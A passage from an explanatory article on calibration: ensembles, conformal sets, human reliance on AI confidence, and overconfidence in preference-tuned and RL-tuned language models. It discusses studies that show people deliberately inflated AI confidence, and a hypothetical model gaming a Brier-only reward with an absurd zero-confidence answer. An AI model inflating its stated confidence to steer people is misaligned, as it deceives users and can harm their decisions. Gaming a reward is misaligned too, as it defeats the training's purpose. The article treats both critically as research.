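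Temperature scaling alone cannot reduce accuracy, but a low temperature can also do so when there are further steps between scaling and the final answer. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) used a method that adjusts the predictions for many test inputs jointly. Lowering the temperature made the adaptive prediction sets smaller but reduced accuracy.

### Why calibration gave smaller sets in 2020

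*PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* reports the opposite, that calibrated probabilities gave smaller sets. The results differ mainly because its method, like the simple conformal method, includes every class whose own probability is above a cutoff and never adds up probabilities. Spreading probability over many unlikely classes therefore doesn't force any of them into the set.

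Temperature still matters for this method because it can change how classes rank across different inputs. Suppose one image has a probability of 1/3 for each of three classes, and another has 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Any cutoff low enough to include the class at 1/4 also includes all three classes of the first image. At a very high temperature, the second image's probabilities approach 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so a cutoff of 0.4 includes two of its classes and none from the first image. The paper argues that calibration should generally improve this ranking, though this isn't guaranteed. With only two classes, temperature can't change the ranking, so the sets stay the same.

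The guarantee is also stricter. In conformal prediction, the 90% is an average over all the held-out samples a team might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give lower coverage. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and here it means that

$$P\bigl(\text{coverage} \ge 1-\epsilon\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

where the outer probability is over the choice of held-out sample. The ImageNet test used $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.00001$ and 20,000 held-out images. To leave a margin for bad luck, the cutoff can exclude the true class for only about 140 of these images, not the 200 that an error rate of 1% would suggest.

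In this test, calibration noticeably reduced the size of the largest set. That is compatible with Dabah and Tirer's finding that calibration hardly changed the average size of simple sets at 90% coverage. Xi and colleagues also found no consistent effect of calibration on simple sets, which were usually smallest at a temperature near 1. The advantage reported in 2020 may therefore be limited to the hardest images or to very strict coverage targets.

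### Why an ensemble is less confident than its members

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained independently from different random starting weights. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty in deep learning, but notes that their advantage narrows when the individual networks are properly calibrated.

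Averaging lowers confidence when the members disagree. If three networks give class A probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, each is 95% confident in its own answer, but the ensemble's confidence in A is only 0.65. An ensemble's confidence can't exceed its members' average confidence, because no member gives the ensemble's answer a higher probability than it gives its own.

If the members are overconfident, this reduction can improve calibration. If they are already calibrated, it can make the ensemble underconfident. Suppose two classes are equally common, and three members are each right 80% of the time, make their errors independently, and always state a confidence of 0.80. Each member is perfectly calibrated. The ensemble takes the answer with the higher average probability:

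| Members' answers | Share of inputs | Ensemble's confidence | Ensemble's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52% | 0.80 | 98.5% |
| Two against one | 48% | 0.60 | 80% |

The ensemble is right about 90% of the time, but its average confidence is 70%. Three independent networks that agree provide stronger evidence than one, and averaging their probabilities doesn't account for this. Applying a temperature of 0.3 to the averaged probabilities nearly corrects both rows, raising the confidences to 0.99 and 0.79. Real ensemble members learn from the same data and share many errors, so their underconfidence is usually smaller.

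Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, show that the problem is general. If every member's average confidence equals its accuracy and the ensemble is more accurate than its average member, then

$$\text{ensemble confidence} \le \text{average member confidence} = \text{average member accuracy} < \text{ensemble accuracy}$$

If each member's confidence in its top answer is calibrated and combining the members improves accuracy, the ensemble's confidence in its top answer can't be calibrated. But if each member's average probability for spam matches the share of messages that are spam, the ensemble's average matches it too.

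Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive how much confidence averaging removes in a two-class task. They take the expected Brier score and subtract what it would be if the stated probabilities were true. The difference, DC, is zero for a calibrated network and negative for an underconfident one. For $M$ members with average $\bar p$,

$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{DC}(p_m) - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m,l}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_m-p_l)^2\bigr]$$

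The last term measures disagreement. If all the members are calibrated, the first term is zero, so the ensemble is underconfident whenever two members differ. In the three-member example, DC is about −0.077.

### Calibrating the ensemble instead of its members

Rahaman and Thiery compared different orders of averaging and scaling on CIFAR-100:

| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
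| Single networks, unscaled | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of unscaled networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Ensemble scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

An ensemble of overconfident members had a much lower ECE and a lower loss than an ensemble of members calibrated before averaging, because averaging offset part of the overconfidence. Scaling after averaging gave better results than either.

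It would be risky to rely on the two effects canceling. Wu and Gales tested ensembles of several designs on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of 121-layer networks had an ECE of 1.58% without scaling, which left almost nothing to correct. An ensemble of small networks with a 1998 design had an ECE of 11.55%, which scaling after averaging reduced to 2.19%.

Adding members to an ensemble can also make calibration worse while improving predictions. When Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with Mixup on small samples of CIFAR-10, increasing the ensemble from one network to 15 raised ECE from 7.3% to 13.9% but improved the Brier score from 0.464 to 0.432. Scaling the 15 networks' averaged predictions lowered ECE to 3.2% and the Brier score to 0.406.

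Scaling before averaging can also work if the temperature is fitted to the ensemble's predictions. When Rahaman and Thiery fitted one shared temperature this way, the members stayed slightly overconfident but their average was nearly calibrated, and the results were similar to scaling afterwards. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, reached the same conclusion on image, graph, tabular and text data. Fitting the temperature for the whole ensemble worked clearly better than fitting one for each member, while scaling before or after averaging made little difference.

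Temperature scaling after averaging has the advantage of never changing the ensemble's answer. If there are two classes and three members give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is 0.57 and the ensemble chooses A. If each member is scaled with a temperature of 0.3 before averaging, the average falls to 0.47 and the ensemble chooses the other class.

Underconfident ensembles also occur outside image classification, as *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found in El Niño forecasting. Temperature scaling after averaging brought the ensembles' ECE into the range of the individual networks. It also removed their disadvantage in cross-entropy and Brier score in short-range forecasts.

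### When one temperature cannot calibrate an ensemble

An ensemble's average prediction doesn't show why the ensemble is uncertain. Three members that all give class A a probability of 0.65 have the same average as members at 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, even though the members in the second case are confident and disagree. Temperature scaling after averaging always gives the two cases the same confidence. Scaling each member first with $T = 2$ gives averages of 0.58 in the first case and 0.60 in the second, so scaling before averaging can change how inputs rank by confidence even with two classes.

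Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, go further and fit two numbers to the held-out data. If $f_m$ are the logits of member $m$ and $\bar f$ is the average over members, the ensemble's probabilities are

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f + c_2 f_m}{c_1}\right)$$

The first number, $c_1$, is an ordinary temperature. The second, $c_2$, increases or reduces the disagreement between members and has no effect on inputs where their logits are identical. This can correct an ensemble that is underconfident on familiar inputs and overconfident on unusual ones, where members tend to disagree more.

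They tested JUCAL on 12 text classification data sets with ensembles of 5 and 50 fine-tuned language models. Temperature scaling after averaging lowered cross-entropy but rarely improved the ranking of inputs or the size of prediction sets. Scaling each member before averaging gave significantly smaller sets, and so did JUCAL, which reduced set size by up to 20% at the same coverage. On most of the data sets, five models with JUCAL did better than 50 models with a single temperature applied after averaging, while using about a tenth of the computation per prediction.

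## How people respond to an overconfident adviser

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a calibrated probability suits readers who take it at face value, even if they differ in how serious they consider each kind of error. But people often form an opinion before they see advice, and many then give the advice too little weight. For them, an inflated probability can lead to better decisions than a calibrated one, because it gets them to follow good advice they would otherwise ignore.

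*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) describes a simple model in which a person answers a two-choice question, sees the adviser's probability, and adopts it only if it exceeds their own confidence by more than 0.10. Suppose both are calibrated, the person at 0.75 and the adviser at 0.80. If the display shows 0.80, the person keeps their own answer and is right 75% of the time. If it shows 0.86, the person follows the adviser and is right 80% of the time. Expected cross-entropy falls from 0.562 to 0.514, even though the person is now overconfident. An ideal reader would follow the calibrated 0.80 and reach 0.500.

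Inflating confidence can also backfire in this model. If the person's accuracy is 0.55 and the adviser's is 0.58, the display has to show a confidence of about 0.66 before the person adopts it. Accuracy then rises by three percentage points, but cross-entropy worsens slightly, from 0.688 to 0.694, because the person is now much too confident.

### The 2022 experiments

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the idea on four tasks with 32 two-choice questions each. Participants had to name the period of a painting, name the American city in a photograph, spot sarcasm in online comments, or judge a person's income level from census data. They answered by moving a pointer along a scale, where the distance from the midpoint showed their confidence. A marker then showed the advice on the same scale, and they could move the pointer again.

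The researchers presented the advice as an AI's, but they produced it by averaging the answers of earlier participants who had worked without help. It was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. Participants learned that it was about 80% accurate but got no feedback on individual questions. The table shows first-round results, before any inflation.

| Task | People alone | People with advice | Advice alone | Responses changed |
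|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% | 52% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% | 56% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 35% |
| Income | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% | 48% |

People moved the pointer about half the time, counting small moves that didn't change the answer. The advice helped on every task, but people would have done better by copying it.

The researchers used these data to fit a model of behaviour in two stages. One small neural network predicts whether a person will react to the advice at all, and a second predicts how far the person will then move. Next, they looked for the display that would give the best final answers according to this model. If $A$ is the logit of the original advice, positive for one answer and negative for the other, the display shows

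$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mathrm{sign}(A)\,(\alpha |A| + \beta)}}$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at least zero. The sign of $A$ never changes, so the display always recommends the same answer. The number $\alpha$ works like the inverse of a temperature, while $\beta$ sets a minimum confidence. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, a confidence of 0.60 becomes 0.80, and even the weakest advice appears at 0.73. The fitted $\beta$ was large, which suggests that people tended to ignore advice unless it looked fairly sure.

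For the main test, the researchers recruited 50 new participants in the United States for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the inflated advice. The inflated advice raised accuracy on nearly all the tasks, and people who saw it changed their responses 3.3 percentage points more often on average. The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate. The researchers then showed the same inflated advice to 50 participants per task in the United Kingdom. Compared with the original advice, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities, and by 5.2 over the two tasks together.

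In the pooled American and British data, inflating the advice had a statistically significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.009). Its effect on people's confidence in the correct answer is much clearer (p = 4 × 10⁻¹¹) but less surprising, since people who move towards a more extreme marker become more confident. A third result, p = 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the American data, is about whether advice helped at all, not whether inflating it helped.

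A smaller follow-up with 100 Americans suggests why inflated confidence helped. One version of the painting advice showed the same near-certain confidence for every answer. Accuracy rose by 11.2 points with this version, 12.8 with the fitted transformation and 10.2 with the original advice. After an adjustment for people's first answers, the constant and fitted versions did about equally well, and both did much better than the original. These figures are rough because each group had only about 25 people. But a constant confidence can't show which answers are doubtful, so much of the benefit probably came from persuading people to follow advice that was usually right.

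In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) adjusted calibrated probabilities to offset a bias in how people interpret them. According to prospect theory, a standard account of how people judge risks, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The researchers therefore displayed more extreme numbers, so a calibrated 0.80 appeared as about 0.94. In experiments on rain forecasts and loans, calibration alone hardly changed how closely people's actions followed the predictions, but adding this adjustment made them follow more closely. People's stated trust was about the same with or without the adjustment. The study measured agreement with the predictions, so it doesn't show that people made better decisions.

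### When the adviser is barely better than the person

In a two-choice task, exactly one side is right whenever the person and the adviser disagree. Let $d$ be the share of disagreements in which the adviser is right. If inflation makes people switch in an extra share $s$ of disagreements, regardless of who is right, their accuracy on those questions changes by

$$s\,(2d - 1)$$

If people and the adviser make errors independently, the accuracies in the table imply a $d$ of 0.84 for paintings and 0.60 for income. An extra switch is then worth about three times as much for paintings as for income. When $d$ is below 0.50, an extra switch does harm on average. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their advice was generally more accurate than individual participants and that they didn't test experts, who may know more than the adviser.

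In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found the opposite with a weaker adviser. Their 126 participants matched each photograph to one of three American cities. The simulated AI was right on 70% of the photographs in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People without help were right on 65.1%.

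| Average confidence shown | Gain in accuracy from advice | Advice adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 points | 40% |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 11.9 points | 57% |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 points | 70% |

As in the 2022 experiments, the overconfident AI persuaded people more often, but here persuasion made the results worse. The study's measure of misuse, which tracks the adoption of wrong advice, rose from 28% to 41%. This fits the AI's small advantage in accuracy. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right and the person wrong on 24% of the photographs, and the reverse would be true on 20%, so switching to the AI's answer at every disagreement would gain very little.

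The two studies also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues used three options and raised confidence by a fixed average amount, without fitting the display to people's behaviour. They didn't tell participants in this experiment how accurate the AI was. Neither study varied the adviser's advantage while holding everything else fixed, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

### Calibrated advice that conflicts with a person's own judgment

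Calibrated confidence can fail people for reasons other than underuse. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that it can make the best decisions practically impossible to find, even for a rational person. They assume that a rational person becomes more willing to act as either their own confidence or the AI's rises.

Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether a treatment will help, and the four combinations of their judgments are equally common. The table shows how often the treatment actually helps.

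| | AI states 0.4 | AI states 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's confidence is low | 60% | 30% |
| Doctor's confidence is high | 20% | 90% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because the treatment helps 40% of the patients it rates at 0.4 and 60% of those it rates at 0.6. The doctor's confidence is also informative, with success rates of 45% when it is low and 55% when it is high. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is to treat the patients in the 60% and 90% cells, which gives the right decision 75% of the time. But this policy requires a doctor with low confidence to treat when the AI gives 0.4 and withhold treatment when it gives 0.6. Among policies where higher confidence never makes treatment less likely, the best is to treat only when both the doctor's and the AI's confidence are high, which is right 70% of the time.

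Confidence is human-aligned if the true probability never falls when either the person's or the AI's confidence rises. Human-aligned calibration requires this as well as ordinary calibration. One way to achieve it is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the AI would state 0.6 or 0.3 to a doctor with low confidence and 0.2 or 0.9 to one with high confidence. The doctor could then treat whenever the AI's number is above 0.5 and be right 75% of the time. The system has to ask for the doctor's opinion first, but it doesn't have to exaggerate.

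Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked the theory on data from the same four tasks that Vodrahalli's group used. Alignment was nearly perfect only in the cities task, which was also the only one where people who received advice did better than the advice alone. They interpret this result cautiously, because the tasks differ in many ways besides alignment.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports the same researchers' follow-up experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, before and after seeing the AI's confidence. The AI was equally well calibrated in the three main groups, but the researchers chose which cards people saw so that participants' confidence was better aligned with the AI's in some groups than in others. When their first guess was not the best one, people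 in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct it. Alignment therefore seems to matter. Multicalibration, the available method for restoring it, reduced the largest alignment error in the worst-aligned group from 0.20 to 0.12, but people made the best guess only about 2 percentage points more often.

### What people learn from an adviser over time

Vodrahalli and colleagues treated people's behaviour as fixed but noted that real users may adapt. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether 200 people would adapt to a miscalibrated AI. Participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately found out whether it was. Over 50 rounds with an overconfident AI, the share of its wrong answers that they accepted fell from 62% in the first ten rounds to 19% in the last ten. Their accuracy rose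 from 55% to 87%, about the same as with an AI whose confidence was not inflated.

People can learn to discount an adviser's inflated confidence, so both the harm from overconfidence and any benefit from its persuasiveness may fade. However, the conditions in this study were unusually favourable. People got feedback after every answer, whereas a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. The AI's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly.

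*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own answers drifted towards the AI adviser's. This improved the calibration of overconfident people when the AI was less confident than they were, and worsened it when the AI was more confident.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) used this drift for teaching. 300 novices judged whether white blood cells were cancerous, practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and then worked alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's answers. Only the first group became better calibrated, with its squared calibration error falling from about 0.063 to 0.041. They had mainly learned to be less extreme in general, and did not become better than the other groups at telling the cells apart. An underconfident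 display was therefore best for teaching, whereas an overconfident one was best in the 2022 experiments, where the goal was to get people to use the advice in front of them. The test took place in the same session, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasts.

### Clinicians and users of language models

Experts can underuse advice even more than the 2022 participants did. Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to each classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, before and after seeing AI advice (*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 2025). In the 1,384 cases where the dermatologist was initially wrong and the AI was right, only 139 (10%) ended with the dermatologist switching to the AI's answer. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less.

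A more confident display would not necessarily have helped them. In the 569 cases where the dermatologist was right and the AI wrong, the dermatologist switched 82 times, or 14%. The net gain was 57 correct answers out of 5,352, which matches the study's reported one-point rise in accuracy. These doctors needed to switch more selectively as well as more often, and inflating every confidence score would not help them judge when to switch.

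The same doctors can also underuse advice at some times and overuse it at others. In the experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The AI's confidence was calibrated throughout, so inflating it by a fixed amount would have pushed doctors in the right direction when their trust was low and in the wrong direction when it was high.

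Language models often express confidence through their wording. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied three models from 2024 in five languages. Even the most accurate model was wrong in 15% of the answers it worded with strong certainty. Participants saw only the opening of an answer to a hard trivia question, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied too much on strongly worded answers in every language. Bilingual speakers were also more likely to ignore an expression of doubt in Japanese than in English, so the same degree of caution can have different effects on different readers. The experiment didn't measure whether people would have been right without the model, and the questions were hard enough that many would have had little relevant knowledge.

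### The objection from deception

Showing people inflated confidence misleads them. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept this objection to their own experiments and say that the method is not currently suitable for practical use. They also measured success by final accuracy, which, as Hullman and colleagues note, ignores that some errors are worse than others. Final accuracy would therefore not reflect the harm done when an inflated number pushes someone past a decision threshold based on how bad each error is. Li and colleagues also warn that a company with its own interests could adjust confidence to steer people into choices that harm them.

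Telling people that an AI's confidence is inflated may remove the benefit of the inflation. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants that the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback on practice questions. The share who recognized the overconfidence rose from 26% to 74%, and misuse fell from 41% to 32%. But participants also trusted the AI's answers less, though these were as accurate as before, and rejected more good advice. They gained 8.0 points in accuracy, which was not significantly different from the 7.2 points gained without the warning. Participants given the same support with a calibrated AI gained 12.5 points.

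*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* proposes keeping the calibrated probability available and labelling any altered version with its purpose. This seems workable for teaching, where a learner can agree to see softened numbers. It is harder to apply to persuasion, because a reader who knows the calibrated probability has little reason to believe the inflated one.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to change people's reliance without changing the AI's confidence. Their system gave reasons for the AI's answer when a user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. The method depended on users reporting their trust after every case, because the researchers could not infer trust reliably from behaviour alone.

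## Overconfidence in language models

Whether a language model is overconfident depends on how its confidence is measured. For example, a model may write "I'm 90% sure" after an answer, give the answer's words a probability of 0.99, and reach the same answer in six of ten attempts. If 80% of such answers are right, the model is overconfident by the first two measures and underconfident by the third.

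### Three confidence signals

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. For a multiple-choice question, these probabilities work much like a classifier's output. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, divide the probability of each option's letter by the total for all the option letters. If A has 0.54, B 0.24, C 0.08 and D 0.04, and tokens that aren't options share the remaining 0.10, the confidence in A is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60.

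Free text is harder to score this way. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer, but the model splits its probability between the two wordings. A low probability for one exact sentence may only mean that there are many ways to phrase the answer.

The second signal is confidence stated in words, such as a percentage that the model writes after its answer. It can be used even when a user sees only the model's text. But the percentage is generated text too, so it need not match the token probabilities from the softmax. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, also consider the extra prompting too much overhead for many large or time-critical systems.

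The third signal is agreement between repeated answers. If seven of ten attempts give Paris, the confidence is 0.7, however the answers are worded. This takes ten times the computation of a single answer, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1. The comparison by Ghosh's group showed that agreement can be more informative than stated confidence even when stated confidence has the lower ECE.

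### Sampling temperature changes the answers

The temperature that users set when generating text enters the same formula as the one in temperature scaling, but it is used differently. Temperature scaling never changes the top answer. During text generation, the program draws the next token at random from the rescaled probabilities, and the model then computes the following token from text that includes the one drawn.

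Suppose a model gives the right one-token answer a probability of 0.80 and a wrong one 0.20. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.67 and 0.33. A system that always picks the most probable answer is still right, and its confidence drops to 0.67, but one that samples at this temperature gives the wrong answer a third of the time.

Raising the sampling temperature does not fix overconfidence, because its effect compounds over longer texts. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.99 at every step and a single alternative has 0.01, 82% of 20-token passages sampled at a temperature of 1 contain only the most probable tokens, compared with 15% at a temperature of 2.

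Sampling temperature also affects how often repeated answers agree. In the one-token example, the right answer makes up about 94% of repeated answers at a temperature of 0.5 and 67% at 2, and all the answers agree as the temperature approaches zero. A team that calibrates agreement at one sampling temperature has to recalibrate if it changes that temperature. It can still sample at one temperature, such as 0.7, and fit a separate one for the probabilities it reports.

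### Preference tuning and how to undo its overconfidence

Pretrained language models, which have learned only to predict the next token in text, tend to give fairly well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Developers then usually tune them to produce responses that people prefer. Xiao and colleagues measured ECEs between 14% and 20%, all from overconfidence, in four preference-tuned open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

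Xiao and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to preference collapse. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response to another. A model that matched them would give the preferred response 70% of the two responses' combined probability, but preference tuning tends to push the share well above that. Xiao and colleagues argue that the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct. They call the problem universal, but they chose their four models for their poor calibration and left out the official Llama-3.1-8B, which was reasonably calibrated in their tests.

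To restore calibration, they trained the models further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using ordinary cross-entropy on the correct letter. In a second version, they also trained on the text of the questions and added a penalty for miscalibration. After each pass in this version, they sorted the training questions into bins by confidence and pulled the confidence in each bin towards the accuracy there. The table shows ECE on new questions from the same benchmarks, with accuracy in brackets.

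| Model | Preference-tuned | With temperature scaling | Trained on answers | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5% (62.3%) | 11.3% (62.3%) | 2.4% (64.1%) | 9.0% (83.4%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% (43.4%) | 6.0% (43.4%) | 3.8% (44.8%) | 4.7% (60.2%) |
| Olmo 2-7B | 15.6% (62.1%) | 6.7% (62.1%) | 5.4% (66.1%) | 9.9% (85.1%) |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% (63.3%) | 8.0% (63.3%) | 6.5% (65.1%) | 9.8% (83.0%) |

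Training on the answers gave the lowest ECE for every model, slightly raised accuracy, and largely preserved the gains from preference tuning. GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's responses to the original's in 46% to 62% of comparisons.

The advantage over temperature scaling is less clear than the table suggests. Temperature scaling had lower class-wise ECE for all four models. On ARC-Challenge, a benchmark that supplied none of the training questions, it also had lower ordinary ECE for two of the four, though the difference was very small for one of them. The accuracy gains in the last column, about 17 to 23 points, fell to between 2 and 8 points on ARC-Challenge.

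Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between the last two columns with an accuracy threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold is in the "calibratable" regime, where further training can in principle remove the calibration error without reducing accuracy. A model above it must have some calibration error, because a perfectly calibrated model with the same accuracy would itself set a higher threshold. In their account, preference-tuned models usually lie below the threshold, and the heavier training in the last column takes them above it.

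The threshold is hard to use in practice because nobody knows how to calculate it for a given architecture, which the researchers list as an open problem. It also can't apply to post-hoc calibration that changes only the confidence, because a system that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer, like the constant model in the first section, has an ECE of zero at any accuracy. The theory therefore concerns the probabilities that a network produces by itself, and a model above the threshold may still be easy to recalibrate afterwards.

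A low ECE is also a poor target on its own. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model only to reduce its calibration error, it moved towards random guessing, with almost no calibration error but 25% accuracy on four-option questions.

### Reinforcement learning for decisions

The January 2026 study by Yaldiz and colleagues compared two ways of tuning a model to make decisions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to output the correct option directly. In reinforcement learning, it writes some reasoning before it decides, and the training algorithm (GRPO) raises the probability of responses that earned higher rewards. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one.

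They tuned three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 500 examples from either CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, or OpenAI Moderation, where the model labels a prompt safe or unsafe. OpenBookQA and XSTest tested the same two skills on unfamiliar data. The table shows accuracy, then ECE, averaged over the three models.

| Test set | Before tuning | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | With the calibration remedy |
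|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0%, 22.6% | 76.3%, 7.4% | 79.8%, 18.7% | 78.4%, 13.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 86.3%, 12.3% | 86.9%, 4.6% | 91.1%, 7.7% | 92.5%, 3.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.4%, 19.3% | 86.5%, 4.2% | 88.5%, 11.3% | 88.9%, 7.6% |
| XSTest | 79.8%, 18.9% | 83.0%, 9.0% | 84.6%, 15.3% | 85.4%, 10.3% |

Models tuned with reinforcement learning were about three points more accurate on average than those tuned with supervised learning, but their ECE was much higher on every test set. The models were even worse calibrated before tuning, so reinforcement learning did not create the overconfidence. Most of the improvement in calibration came from making fewer mistakes. On OpenAI Moderation, the smallest model was wrong on 12.20% of prompts after reinforcement learning, and its ECE was also 12.20%. The two numbers match when a model is almost certain of everything, so its confidence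 was no help in choosing which decisions to check.

To find the cause, Yaldiz and colleagues measured the probability of the decision token, which names the chosen option. They sampled 64 responses to each question from the untuned models. The decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and task. Reinforcement learning can only make existing kinds of response more likely, and there were hardly any low-confidence responses to reinforce.

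The reward would not have favored doubt anyway. Suppose the reasoning points to "safe", and that is right in 80% of such cases. If the model picks "safe" with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6\,p$$

This is 0.68 at the calibrated probability of 0.80 and 0.80 at a probability of 1, so the reward pushes the model towards certainty.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that led to a different answer. The decision changed in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision token usually still had a probability close to 1. They conclude that the token merely extracts the conclusion of the reasoning. Its probability measures how clearly the reasoning names an option and carries little information about whether the option is right. Comparing repeated answers could still reveal some doubt, if the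 reasoning in different attempts leads to different options.

Their remedy stops the reward from affecting the decision token. Instead, a cross-entropy term moves the token's probability towards 1 after a correct decision and towards an even split between the options after a wrong one.

With two options, the balance point of this training matches the true rate. In the same example, suppose the model picks "safe" at random with a probability of 0.80. It picks "safe" and is right 64% of the time, which gives "safe" a target of 1. It picks the wrong option, whether "safe" or "unsafe", 32% of the time, which gives "safe" a target of 0.5. It correctly picks "unsafe" the other 4% of the time, which gives "safe" a target of 0. The average target is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, so the training leaves the probability unchanged. With more options, the balance point no longer matches the true rate exactly.

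The remedy lowered ECE relative to plain reinforcement learning in all twelve combinations of model and test set, by up to 8.4 points, and usually preserved accuracy. The clearest exceptions were on CommonsenseQA, where the two larger models lost 2.7 and 1.4 points of accuracy. Supervised tuning still had lower ECE than the remedy in nine of the twelve combinations.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because only the models trained with it reasoned before deciding. A supervised model that also reasoned might be just as overconfident. The results also leave out temperature scaling and cover only one family of fairly small models.

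### Rewards that score the stated confidence

Another line of work has the model state a confidence and includes it in the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier score to the usual reward for correctness. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence,

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence $p$, which gives $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This reward increases with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

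Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence, while an honest answer with $p = 0.6$ would lose 0.24 on average. With the correctness term added, the honest answer earns 0.36 on average and the absurd one earns nothing.

Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score would bring the problem back, because the honest answer would then earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, less than the absurd one. This is why the proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards* requires a bounded scoring rule. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward but avoids the problem by fixing the answer first and training only the confidence that follows, which keeps accuracy stable but can't improve it.

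*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports much better calibration than ordinary reinforcement learning, and about the same accuracy, on several data sets, including tasks outside the training data. Its method also did better than separate classifiers trained to judge the model's answers afterwards. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) extends the idea by having the model output its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

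Such rewards don't guarantee that a model learns to spot its errors, as the training by Wang, Luo and colleagues showed (see the first section).

### When guessing pays

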